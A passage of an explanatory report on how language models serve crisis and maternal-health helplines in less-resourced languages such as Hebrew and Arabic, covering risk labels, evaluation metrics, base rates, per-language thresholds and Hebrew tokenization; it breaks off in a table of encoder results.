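# How well language models serve crisis and health helplines in less-resourced languages, and how the gaps are measured

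## What helplines ask of language models, and what makes a language low-resource

A crisis helpline is a service that people in acute distress can phone or message, usually for free and without giving a name. Some helplines focus on suicide, others take any kind of emotional distress, and related services answer health questions from pregnant women and new mothers. In recent years, researchers and helplines have begun testing whether language models, programs that learn the patterns of a language from large amounts of text, can help the people who answer. Most of these models were trained mainly on English. Many callers use Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi, Telugu or another language for which developers had much less text. It is hard to measure whether the models serve these callers worse, and by how much.

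### A chat line at work

Sahar, an Israeli charity, runs a text-only helpline in Hebrew and Arabic. According to Sahar's *Supporting Victims of Anxiety and Trauma in Israel*, its 465 active volunteers handled 64,000 chats in 2025, or about 175 a day. The Hebrew line is open round the clock and the Arabic line for six hours a day. Volunteers train for four months and then work a three-hour shift each week from home, according to an article that The Jerusalem Post produced in cooperation with Sahar. The Arabic line, which opened in 2011, has its own volunteers and training.

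On a crisis chat helpline, volunteers answer the messages, and an exchange can last up to 40 minutes. A licensed mental health professional supervises every shift and advises on difficult chats (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, 2025). When traffic is heavy, one volunteer may handle several chats at once, with people at different points of crisis. *CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) links that load to mistakes and slow replies, and links slow replies to people giving up and leaving.

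Afterwards the volunteer writes a summary and fills in a short survey about the conversation's main topic and the person's suicide risk. The volunteer rates the risk as "no risk", "general" if the person showed signs of suicidal thinking, or "immediate" if they might act at any moment. A model trained on Sahar's chats learns to classify risk from these ratings.

### Three jobs, and what a mistake costs in each

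A model can flag helpline conversations in which someone may be at risk. Given the chat so far or the transcript of a phone call, it returns yes or no, and a yes sends the conversation to a supervisor. It can miss someone at risk or flag someone who is not. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, a study of Lebanon's national lifeline, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) weigh these errors very unequally, because a needless review takes a few minutes of a supervisor's time, while missing a high-risk caller could have far graver consequences.

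The few minutes a supervisor spends on each false alarm add up. Sahar handles 175 chats a day. If 17% of them carry some suicide risk, roughly the share in its Hebrew records, and a tenth of the remaining 145 set off a false alarm, supervisors have 14 or 15 extra conversations to review every day. Ma and colleagues want helplines to have an estimate like this before they start using any such system. A false alarm takes up only a few minutes if it leads to nothing more than a second look. If it led straight to a police visit or a hospital admission, the person wrongly flagged would suffer too.

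When a model sorts messages by urgency, it ranks them instead of giving each a yes or no. If ten people are waiting and two volunteers are free, the ranking determines who is answered first. A wrong ranking makes someone wait longer but doesn't remove anyone from the queue. How much the delay matters depends on the length of the queue and what the message was about. On a maternal health line, for example, a woman reporting heavy bleeding may wait behind six questions about vitamins. If a line had one queue for two languages and its model consistently ranked Arabic messages below equally urgent Hebrew ones, every Arabic speaker would still get an answer, but later, and a count of missed cases would not reveal the delay.

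Astrin and colleagues' system, CARE, drafts replies for volunteers, who still do the answering themselves. Sahar teaches its volunteers to mirror what the person seems to feel, ask open questions, and propose a next step only once the person feels heard. General-purpose models tend to offer blanket reassurance instead. Astrin and colleagues give "Don't worry, it will be fine" as an example of what not to send; their better version admits that the counsellor cannot imagine the pain and offers to listen. A volunteer who notices a bad draft loses a few seconds, but one with four chats open may send it and so dismiss the person's despair. These errors are also harder to count than missed cases because many different replies might have been suitable.

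### Where the risk labels come from

To train or test a flagging model, researchers need conversations already labelled as risky or not. At Sahar, volunteers label chats using their own judgement, but published accounts differ on how strict that judgement is meant to be. Grimland and colleagues write that volunteers mark a chat as suicide risk when the person directly states thoughts of ending their life. Astrin and colleagues, describing the same service, also count expressions of hopelessness. A model trained on these labels will reproduce whichever rule the volunteers actually followed.

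Grimland and colleagues checked the labels by having three clinical psychologists who specialise in suicide prevention review 600 chats blind. Agreement was 0.731 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but some cases remain in dispute even when specialists review the chats.

Other lines work through a fixed set of questions, very often the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Its distributor, the Columbia Lighthouse Project, in *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, offers it free in more than 150 country-specific languages. Five of its items concern suicidal thoughts. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, give the wording, which runs in order of severity roughly like this:

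1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. actual thoughts of killing oneself
3. thoughts about how one might do it
4. some intention of acting on those thoughts
5. a plan, at least partly worked out, and the intention to carry it out

The person asking marks each item yes or no. Organisations and researchers set their own thresholds for interpreting the answers. Ma and colleagues labelled a call "at-risk" if the operator recorded a yes to item 1 or 2, and "high-risk" if the operator recorded a yes to any of items 3 to 5, so one call can have both labels. Bjureberg and colleagues report that under the scale's general guidelines, a yes to item 3 means moderate risk, and high risk begins at item 4 or with recent suicidal behaviour. A caller who has thought about a method but has no intention of using it is therefore high-risk in the Lebanese data and moderate-risk under the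 guidelines. Anyone comparing "high-risk" figures from two studies needs to check how each study defines the term.

None of these labels records what the person went on to do. Ma and colleagues say that at best their model reproduces the operator's assessment, including any mistakes, and that they never observed suicidal behaviour. Assessments can be poor predictors of outcomes. Bjureberg and colleagues followed 18,684 patients of a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm whom staff were meant to screen with the C-SSRS. Within a year, 107 of them had died by suicide, of whom only 44 had scored 3 or higher on the five-step scale. At any cut-off, at most 1.2% of the patients above it died by suicide during follow-up.

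Much of that is because suicide is rare, and a better questionnaire would not fix it. In the first week, 0.07% of the patients died by suicide. Suppose a test were right 95% of the time, both for patients who will die by suicide that week and for those who will not. Among 100,000 such patients, 70 would die by suicide within the week. The test would flag 66 or 67 of them, along with almost 5,000 others, so about 1.3% of its alarms would be true. These were emergency patients, and the exact figures would differ on a chat line, but the rarity of suicide would limit the share of true alarms there too. When a paper reports that a model found most of the high-risk callers, it means the model flagged most of the callers a counsellor had judged to be at high risk.

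### Short of data, however many people speak it

In this report, a low-resource language is one with little text, speech or labelled data for training and testing models, however many speakers it has. Researchers have never settled on a definition, and the 150 papers that *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) covers do not share one. The most common criterion in those papers was a lack of data, most often labelled data, but some used the number of native speakers or the absence of basic software.

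The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available in it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two official languages, labelled X and Y. X has 29 million native speakers and had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Y has 18 million speakers and had only 5,500 articles. The mismatch persists in newer collections of web text. *FineWeb2* (2025) holds 74.6 billion words of Dutch and 60.3 billion of Indonesian, although Indonesia alone has many times the population of the Dutch-speaking countries.

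*Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects to the term "low-resource". It lists papers that apply the term to Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and even Dutch, and argues that for languages with millions of speakers, the material exists and researchers should collect it. That seems fair for news text, but much less so for helpline material, which is confidential and can't be scraped from the web. Ma and colleagues could study the Lebanese calls only because the recordings stayed inside the helpline, which transcribed them on site and removed names before any text left the building.

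"Low-resource" makes more sense as a relative term, as *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) treats it, describing how much data one language has compared with another. Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by counting Wikipedia pages and the labelled datasets in two large catalogues. English was in class 5 and Hebrew in class 3, the class for languages with a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Hebrew has gained resources since then. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a Hebrew model, was trained on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hebrew also has models for classifying text, including *NeoDictaBERT* (2025). Grimland and colleagues' Hebrew lexicon of suicide risk covers 20 themes, such as hopelessness and loneliness, with up to 400 or more phrases for a single theme.

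Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has around 10 million native speakers, about as many people as speak Hebrew. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025) lists a text collection of 40 million tokens for training language models. Dicta-LM 3.0's training data has roughly 2,500 times as much Hebrew, though methods of counting tokens differ. Tigrinya has a few small models, but Gaim and Park reviewed more than 40 studies and found no work on dialogue systems, and most of the existing data is news, so models still have to be adapted to health care.

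Levantine Arabic, the everyday speech of Lebanon and its neighbours, is short of data even though Arabic as a whole has plenty. Callers in crisis speak dialect, but much of what developers have built and tested is for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI platform, describes dialects as significantly underrepresented in current models, and *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) notes that most evaluations still focus on the standard language. Dialects also have no standard spelling, which caused difficulties for *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) even though native speakers curated every item. Some tools for dialect do exist, and Ma and colleagues tested two of them.

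*Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024), a study of machine translation for suicide-related vocabulary, raises the concern that speakers of low-resource languages may unfairly be subject to the same tools as everyone else but with worse performance.

### One message, several kinds of model

In an invented example, someone writes to a helpline in Hebrew: "I gave my sister the cat today. It'll be easier for everyone when I'm not around." The message contains no word for death or suicide. An attentive volunteer would ask what the person means, and the answer might well determine which box the volunteer ticks at the end of the conversation.

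An encoder, the best known of which is BERT, turns this message into a long list of numbers. It learned to do this by predicting hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text, but that training gave it no output for risk. Researchers add one by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on labelled examples, in this case old chats with the volunteers' verdicts attached. The fine-tuned model then gives the message a single risk score, such as 0.62, and the service sets the threshold for an alarm. Models of this kind are small and do not write replies.

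A large language model (LLM) generates text. Depending on its instructions, it can answer a yes-or-no question about a message or draft a reply for the volunteer to send. Using a model with instructions but no training on examples of the task is called zero-shot use. LLMs can also be fine-tuned, and Ma and colleagues tested theirs both ways on the same calls.

Domain adaptation is a step between training on ordinary text and training on labelled examples. The model is trained further on the service's own conversations, which don't need labels. For example, "when I'm not around" is mostly about holidays and office cover on the open web, but in helpline chats it mostly means something else, such as the person's own death. A model can learn this difference from the chats alone.

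Models also differ in the language of their training text. The training text of a single-language model such as AlephBERT, an encoder for Hebrew, includes the phrase in many Hebrew sentences. A multilingual model is trained on many languages, usually in very unequal amounts. Joshi and colleagues note that it needs plain text in every language but labels in only some of them, so training on labelled English chats might help it classify Hebrew ones. An English-centred model is trained mostly on English, whether or not it accepts Hebrew. One can give it the Hebrew message directly, though this may not work well, or translate the message by machine and classify the English, which is known as translate-then-classify. A good translation lets one use the model in its strongest language, but a mistranslation of "not around" as "out of town" would lose the warning.

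These families overlap. A quarter of the training text for Dicta-LM 3.0 was English, and a second version of NeoDictaBERT was trained on more English than Hebrew.

### The comparison one would want

An ideal test of whether a model serves Arabic speakers worse than Hebrew speakers would use the same people in the same crisis, with the same risk labels, and change only the language. Helplines do not produce records like that. Sahar has chats in both languages, but nearly everything else about them differs. The Hebrew records that Astrin and colleagues used contain 30,232 chats from 2019 to 2023, with about 17% labelled as general risk. The Arabic records contain 2,376 chats from 2021 to 2025, with about 9.5% labelled as general risk. Different volunteers assigned the labels, and Sahar's chief executive told The Jerusalem Post that the Arabic line receives a changing mix of problems, including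 family difficulties and violence in Arab communities. If a model scored lower on the Arabic chats, the cause might be how well the model handles Arabic, but it might equally be the smaller training set, the rarer positive cases, or volunteers who judged risk differently. Grimland and colleagues excluded the Arabic chats entirely.

Researchers can create matching data in two languages by translating real calls. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the Lebanese calls into English, keeping the same labels and the same division into training and test sets. The English text covers 383 calls, but no caller spoke those words, and it contains translation errors as well as speech recognition errors. Researchers can also write a description of one emergency and translate it into many languages. This keeps the content the same, but people in distress seldom describe an emergency as neatly as a researcher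 does.

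## What common scores show and what they hide

Even when the test cases in two languages match well, the size of the performance gap depends on which score researchers use. Most scores in helpline studies come from four counts that compare the model's flags with counsellors' labels. A true positive (TP) is a risky conversation that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a risky one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a conversation that the model flags although it is not risky, and a true negative (TN) is a non-risky one that it does not flag.

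One LLM that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on the Lebanese calls, in English translation, gave these counts on the 60 calls of the high-risk test:

| | Model flags the call | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator recorded high risk | 16 (TP) | 2 (FN) |
| Operator did not | 6 (FP) | 36 (TN) |

All of the following scores come from that table.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
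| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all calls | 52/60 = 86.7% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 16/18 = 88.9% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 36/42 = 85.7% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16/22 = 72.7% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 2/38 = 5.3% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32/40 = 80.0% |
| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) | 80/94 = 85.1% |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the F1 scores of both classes | (80.0 + 90.0)/2 = 85.0% |

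Recall matters most to the caller at risk, and precision to the supervisor who reviews the alarms. The false omission rate is the share of risky conversations among those the model did not flag, which a helpline needs to know if nobody will review those conversations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F2 gives more weight to recall, and its formula counts a missed caller four times as much as a false alarm. That weight is a convention, and no helpline derived it from the consequences of its own errors. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for the "high-risk" class and F1 for the "not high-risk" class.

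Two more scores need a number for each call instead of a yes or no. Ma and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to the answer "yes". Lowering the threshold for an alarm step by step raises both recall and the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve. The area under it is

ROC-AUC = ∫ recall d(false positive rate),

which equals the share of pairs, one risky call and one other, in which the risky call has the higher score (a tie counts as half). The test has 18 × 42 = 756 such pairs. The model's ROC-AUC of 92.6% means it put about 700 of them in the right order. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall,

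PR-AUC = ∫ precision d(recall),

and here it was 80.8%. A model that ranked calls at random would have a ROC-AUC of about 50% on any test, but its PR-AUC would be about equal to the share of risky calls, here 30%.

### Two useless classifiers

Some models in the Lebanese study gave the same answer to every call. One answered "no" to all 60 calls in the high-risk test. Its accuracy was 70%, because 42 of the calls were not high-risk. Its F1 was 82.4% for those 42 calls and zero for the 18 high-risk ones, so its macro-F1 was 41.2%. Another model answered "yes" to all 75 calls in the at-risk test, 39 of which were at-risk. Its F1 was 68.4% for the at-risk calls and zero for the rest, so its macro-F1 was 34.2%.

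Both scores are poor and similar, but recall is 0% in one case and 100% in the other. The first model would flag no calls for review, while the second would flag every call, leaving supervisors with as much to review as if they had no model. If one multilingual model behaved the first way in Arabic and the second way in Hebrew, macro-F1 scores like these would make Arabic look slightly better served.

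F2 can still favor a useless model. On the at-risk test, the model that flagged everyone has an F2 of 84.4%, while a fine-tuned model that found 30 of the 39 at-risk callers and raised only nine false alarms has 76.9%. A helpline choosing by F2 alone would pick the first. Flagging everyone scores so high because half the calls in this test came from at-risk callers. If only 1% had, its F2 would be below 5%.

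Accuracy can mislead with working models too. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network built on an encoder with a simple model based on word frequencies. Both were tested on SafeUT, an American crisis text line, where counsellors had rated 14.7% of encounters above low risk. The network found 62% of these higher-risk encounters and the simple model found 40%. Yet accuracy, calculated from the published figures, was about 88% for the network and 89% for the simple model, because the simple model raised fewer false alarms among the many low-risk encounters. Labelling every encounter low risk would have scored 85%. The models' ROC-AUC scores were also close, at 90.4% and 88.2%, which suggests that the simple model ranked encounters nearly as well and that much of its poor recall came from where its threshold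 was set.

### When risk is rarer than in the test

Of the calls in the Lebanese high-risk test, 30% were positive. The line as a whole probably has a smaller share, because operators can skip the more serious questions when earlier answers give no reason to ask them, and calls without a usable answer dropped out. If p is the share of contacts at high risk, then

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

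The table below applies the model's recall of 88.9% and specificity of 85.7% to 1,000 contacts. The two middle rows use rates from SafeUT, where 14.7% of encounters were at moderate risk or above and 5.4% were at high risk or led to an emergency referral.

| Share at high risk | Flagged | Of these, truly high-risk | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 367 | 267 | 73% | 33 |
| 14.7% | 252 | 130 | 52% | 16 |
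| 5.4% | 183 | 48 | 26% | 6 |
| 1% | 150 | 9 | 6% | 1 |

The model tells calls apart equally well in every row, so its ROC-AUC would be 92.6% in all of them. Adding ordinary calls adds pairs, but the share of pairs in the right order stays the same. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of the curve. The false positive rate divides false alarms by all negative cases, so it can stay low while the number of false alarms grows. Here the rate is 14.3% in every row, which in the bottom row means 141 false alarms for nine true ones.

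This matters when comparing languages because risk is seldom equally common in both. At Sahar's rates of general risk, 17% in Hebrew and 9.5% in Arabic, the model's precision would be 56% and 40%, and its F1 69% and 55%, even if its recall and specificity were the same in both languages. The 14-point gap in F1 would come entirely from how often risk occurs, but a reader who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that the model handles Arabic much worse. PR-AUC has the same weakness. According to *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023), even the order of models by PR-AUC can change when the mix of classes in the test set differs from the mix in real use.

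The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when the sample changes, but they may not. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who had the outcome with people who did not, often in equal numbers. Cohort studies follow a whole group of patients. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled results by type of study. For self-harm treated in hospital, recall was 82% and ROC-AUC was 0.93 in the case-control studies, compared with 46% and 0.80 in the cohort studies. The studies also differed in other ways, and their outcome was a later hospital visit, not a counsellor's rating. Still, a test set in which half the chats are clear emergencies and half are small talk is likely to inflate a model's recall as well as its precision.

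### What eighteen callers can show

The test has 18 high-risk calls, so each one changes recall by 5.6 percentage points. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have shifted the result. The usual textbook interval for a share p̂ of n cases is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 16 out of 18, it runs from 74% to 103%, even though recall can't exceed 100%. For the model that found none of the 18, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

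Ma and colleagues used the Wilson interval instead, which is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 97% for 16 out of 18, and 0% to 18% for 0 out of 18. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known true values. With 100 test items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases, also produced intervals that were too narrow on small tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for simple shares. For F1, which is not a simple share, they draw many plausible versions of the four counts and compute the score for each.

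Estimating a recall of about 89% to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 risky cases. If 1% of contacts are high-risk, a helpline would need to label about 15,000 contacts to find that many. Sahar's Arabic records contain about 225 chats with general risk, so a test set of a fifth of the records, a common size, would have about 45.

Researchers can learn more from a small sample when it has the same cases in both languages, because they can compare the model's two answers to each case. A call that is hard in any language then affects both results. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that use this pairing are narrower when results in the two languages tend to rise and fall together. The informative cases are those the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other, and separate recall figures for each language do not show how many there were.

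### One threshold for every language

A model may rank Arabic chats by risk as well as it ranks Hebrew ones, yet give the Arabic chats lower scores. ROC-AUC within each language would then be equal, since it depends only on the order. But if the service raised an alarm at 0.5 in both languages, it would miss a larger share of the Arabic speakers at risk.

Several recent studies found that confidence thresholds set in English do not carry over well to other languages. In these studies, a model answers when its confidence is above the threshold and leaves the remaining cases to a person. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), the threshold that kept errors among accepted answers within 5% was 0.52 for English but ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on 1,000 English items to guarantee 95% accuracy, but the guarantee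 did not hold in other languages, even though the usual measure of calibration error stayed low. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) covers 25 models and 13 languages other than English. Accuracy fell in all of them, slightly in well-resourced languages and sharply in Swahili and Tamil. Confidence fell only about half as far, so the models were overconfident.

None of this data came from helplines, and the first two studies relied largely on short commands to voice assistants. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* advises setting a separate threshold for each language using a few hundred labelled items. That may be too few for a helpline, because 300 of Sahar's Arabic chats would include about 28 with general risk, leaving the new threshold uncertain. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) adds that if a model passes an unusually large share of one language's cases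 to people, the service should collect more training data in that language rather than lower its standard.

### Averages over languages

A single score for a multilingual model can come from pooling all the cases or from averaging the languages' scores. In a pooled score, the language with the most cases counts the most. Sahar's records contain about 5,140 Hebrew chats with general risk and 225 Arabic ones. A model that found 85% of the Hebrew cases and none of the Arabic ones would have a pooled recall of 81%.

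A plain average gives each language equal weight and would show 42.5% here, which is low enough to signal a problem. It can hide more when there are ten languages. If recall is 90% in nine and 20% in the tenth, the average is 83%. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a real case from a general language test on which guessing scores 50%. Averaged over six model families, accuracy was 98% in the best-resourced languages, 94% and 83% in the two middle groups, and 65% in the least-resourced. The mean of the four groups is 85%, 20 points above the score for the least-resourced group. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025), a study of translating text in images, calls this a "masking effect" and recommends reporting results for every language.

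Separate results for each language can also show a gap that isn't there. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a well-known set of school mathematics problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. About ten of those points disappeared once the scoring program could read French numbers, which use a comma where English has a decimal point. Correcting faulty translations removed most of the rest and left a gap of 1.2 points. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because answers it wrote in Bengali numerals had been marked wrong. The researchers looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, which favours corrections that raise scores. That bias doesn't affect the number-format corrections, which fixed faults in the scoring.

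Helpline tests can go wrong in the same way. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as "no" whenever their program could not read it. If a model wrote "yes" in an unexpected form more often in one language, its recall in that language would drop even if it recognised risk equally well. Translated test sets can have the opposite effect. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* found that the gap looks smaller on sets translated by LLMs than on sets translated by humans.

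### What a comparison should report

For each language separately, a reader needs at least the following:

- the number of cases and of risky cases, where they came from, and whether the same people labelled them by the same rule
- the four counts, the threshold behind them and how the researchers chose it, and the number of answers the program could not read
- recall and precision with intervals suited to small samples, and ROC-AUC where the model gives scores
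- the alarms and missed cases to expect per 1,000 contacts at the service's own rate of risk
- if the same cases exist in both languages, how many the model got right in only one of them

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, supports much of this. Its 27 items, drawn up with the help of some 200 survey participants, include the number of outcome events in each analysis, the reasons for any threshold, a justification of the sample size, and results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Authors should also state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups. The checklist does not mention language, so a study could follow it and still report one figure for Hebrew and Arabic speakers together.

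Researchers disagree about which scores to report. Ma and colleagues want recall and PR-AUC alongside macro-F1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 measures and advise against both F1 and PR-AUC, partly because neither accounts for true negatives. They see no grounds for calling ROC-AUC misleading when risk is rare, since it is meant to measure only ranking. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also rejects the general claim that PR-AUC is the better score for rare outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting ROC-AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, the spread of the scores in each group, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. They allow recall and precision only as extras.

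Net benefit is TP/N − w × FP/N, where N is the number of contacts and w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the good of finding one person at risk. If a helpline would accept nine needless reviews for each high-risk caller found, w is 1/9. With that w, the model in the first table is worth using when 30% of calls are high-risk, because its net benefit is 0.256, compared with 0.222 for reviewing every call. When 1% of calls are high-risk, its net benefit is just below zero, so the helpline would do better with no alarms. At that rate, the model is worth using only if the helpline would accept about 16 false alarms per high-risk caller found. Many helplines might well accept that if each review takes a few minutes.

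The four counts are worth printing whichever side is right about F1, because anyone who also has the rate of risk can use them to repeat this calculation with their own w. The plot of predicted against observed risk is harder to provide because it needs more cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 in the rarer group, and the Lebanese high-risk test had 18.

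## Hebrew, multilingual and English-centred models on general language tests

Most comparisons of language models in Hebrew use general tests, such as finding names in news text, judging whether a comment is positive, or answering questions about an encyclopedia article. These tests are far bigger than the Lebanese test of 60 calls, and other researchers can repeat them. In 2021, a model trained only on Hebrew clearly beat the best-known multilingual model. As of 2026, the strongest general models do almost as well in Arabic or Hindi as in English, though a Hebrew model can still beat a general model three times its size on some Hebrew tasks.

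### What a written Hebrew word contains

Hebrew joins short words such as "to", "the", "in" and "and" to the front of the next word. In *AlephBERT*, Seker, Bandel and colleagues (2021) split the two written words for "to the White House" into five units: to, the, house, the, white. The first "the" is not written because it follows the prefix for "to", so לבית can mean "to the house" or "to a house".

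Everyday Hebrew spelling also leaves out most vowels, although marks for them exist, and readers work out the word from context. Zeldes (2018), in *A Characterwise Windowed Approach to Hebrew Morphological Segmentation*, lists the missing vowels and the high ambiguity of written Hebrew among the reasons words are hard to split automatically. Chriqui and Yahav (2021), in *HeBERT & HebEMO*, give the example of נעל (*na'al*), which can mean "shoe", "locked" or "wore", and in slang "stupid". Adding one letter gives נעלו, which can mean "his shoe", "locked it" or "they locked".

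Verbs and adjectives show gender as well. A tired man writes *ayef* and a tired woman writes *ayefa*, and anyone replying has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "you". One English word can therefore have several Hebrew forms, and each form appears less often in a model's training data.

### Cutting a word into pieces

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare one into several pieces. Multilingual BERT, a Google encoder for 104 languages, has about 120,000 vocabulary entries, but Seker and colleagues counted only 2,450 that contain Hebrew letters. Chriqui and Yahav's Hebrew encoder, HeBERT, has 30,000 entries, and AlephBERT has 52,000.

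The sensible way to split נעלו, in the sense of "his shoe", is into נעל ("shoe") and ו ("his"). A vocabulary with tens of thousands of Hebrew entries has room for נעל, and perhaps for the whole word. With only 2,450 entries, the split might be נ + ע + לו. In this hypothetical split, the first two pieces are single letters that occur in thousands of unrelated words, and the last is spelled like the word for "to him", so the model has to reconstruct "shoe" from pieces unrelated to its meaning.

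Researchers measure this splitting by fertility, the average number of pieces per word:

fertility = (1/N) × Σ (pieces in word i), over all N words.

A fertility of 1 means that the vocabulary contains every word in the text. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) found clear differences between multilingual BERT and single-language models in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish, and notes that multilingual BERT can give each language only a small share of its vocabulary. Lower fertility is not always better. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) warns that very low fertility can mean a model has memorised whole words, which may obscure how the language builds them.

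Splitting words into more pieces makes the input longer. AlephBERT, HeBERT and multilingual BERT all accept at most 512 pieces, which is about 340 words at 1.5 pieces per word and about 170 at 3, so a long helpline chat would lose more of its beginning or end at the higher rate. With an LLM priced by the token, the same message would cost twice as much at 3 pieces per word as at 1.5. *Dicta-LM 3.0* reports choosing which general models to build on partly by how compactly each one encoded Hebrew.

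Splitting also seems to reduce accuracy. Gueta, Shmidman and colleagues (2022), in *Large Pre-Trained Models with Extra-Large Vocabularies*, sorted test words by how many pieces each model cut them into. On grammatical tasks, all the models were nearly perfect on words they kept whole and did worse as the number of pieces rose. For names, the score dropped sharply if even one word of the name was split. This weakness is easy to miss because the overall scores were high.

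Words that get split also tend to be rare, and rare words are harder anyway. A better test is to enlarge the vocabulary and keep the training data the same, as Gueta and colleagues did with AlephBERTGimmel. It was trained on the same roughly two billion words as AlephBERT but has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. Its F1 was 86.3 for names, compared with 83.6 for AlephBERT, and 96.2 for parts of speech, compared with 95.8. The training procedure also changed a little, so the larger vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement.

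A way of splitting Hebrew words that helps a model find names may make it worse at judging sentiment, the task closer to what a helpline needs. Chriqui and Yahav trained small models on Hebrew Wikipedia that differed in how they split words. Splitting at grammatical boundaries gave an F1 of 0.92 for finding names, compared with 0.79 for pieces chosen by letter statistics. On sentiment, the grammatical pieces scored 0.65 and the statistical ones 0.79, though the latter score fell to 0.71 when the statistical vocabulary was enlarged from 30,000 to 50,000 entries.

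### AlephBERT, HeBERT and multilingual BERT in 2021

These three encoders all have 12 layers, so the main differences between them are their training text and vocabulary. Multilingual BERT's Hebrew came from Wikipedia. HeBERT added about a billion words of web text, and AlephBERT added 774 million words of tweets on top of that, for a total of 1.9 billion words. Tweets made up 72% of its sentences. Seker and colleagues fine-tuned all three on the same tasks:

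| Task | Multilingual BERT | HeBERT | AlephBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into units (F1) | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Parts of speech (F1) | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Finding names (F1) | 79.1 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| Sentiment, original test (accuracy) | 92.1 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment, duplicates removed (accuracy) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 89.0 |

Multilingual BERT trails AlephBERT by less than a point at splitting words but by almost six points at finding names. In Chriqui and Yahav's tests, however, multilingual BERT scored higher than the Hebrew model HeBERT at tagging parts of speech, 0.94 to 0.92.

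The two rows for sentiment come from the same collection of social media comments. Seker and colleagues found that some comments appeared in both the training and the test data, and removing duplicates cut the collection from 12,804 comments to 8,465. Removing them also lowered multilingual BERT's score far more than AlephBERT's, taking it from half a point ahead to almost five points behind. A model can label a duplicate correctly by memorising the label in training, even if it handles Hebrew poorly. A helpline could make the same mistake by putting some of a frequent caller's near-identical chats in the training data and others in the test data.

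Another score in Chriqui and Yahav's paper also favours multilingual BERT, the weaker model in Hebrew, without showing that it handles Hebrew better. The models had to fill in missing pieces of text, and perplexity measured how uncertain they were about the right piece. Multilingual BERT had a perplexity of 1, the best possible, and HeBERT had 3.24. Multilingual BERT had only about 2,000 Hebrew pieces to choose from, so it had far fewer wrong options.

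### Hebrew encoders since then

Developers have released several more Hebrew encoders. *HalleluBERT* (2025), which introduces one of them, describes HeRo, from 2023, as trained on 47.5 GB of cleaned web text. *NeoDictaBERT* compares older and newer models, including mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from 2025:

| Encoder | Question answering (F1) | Names (F1) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
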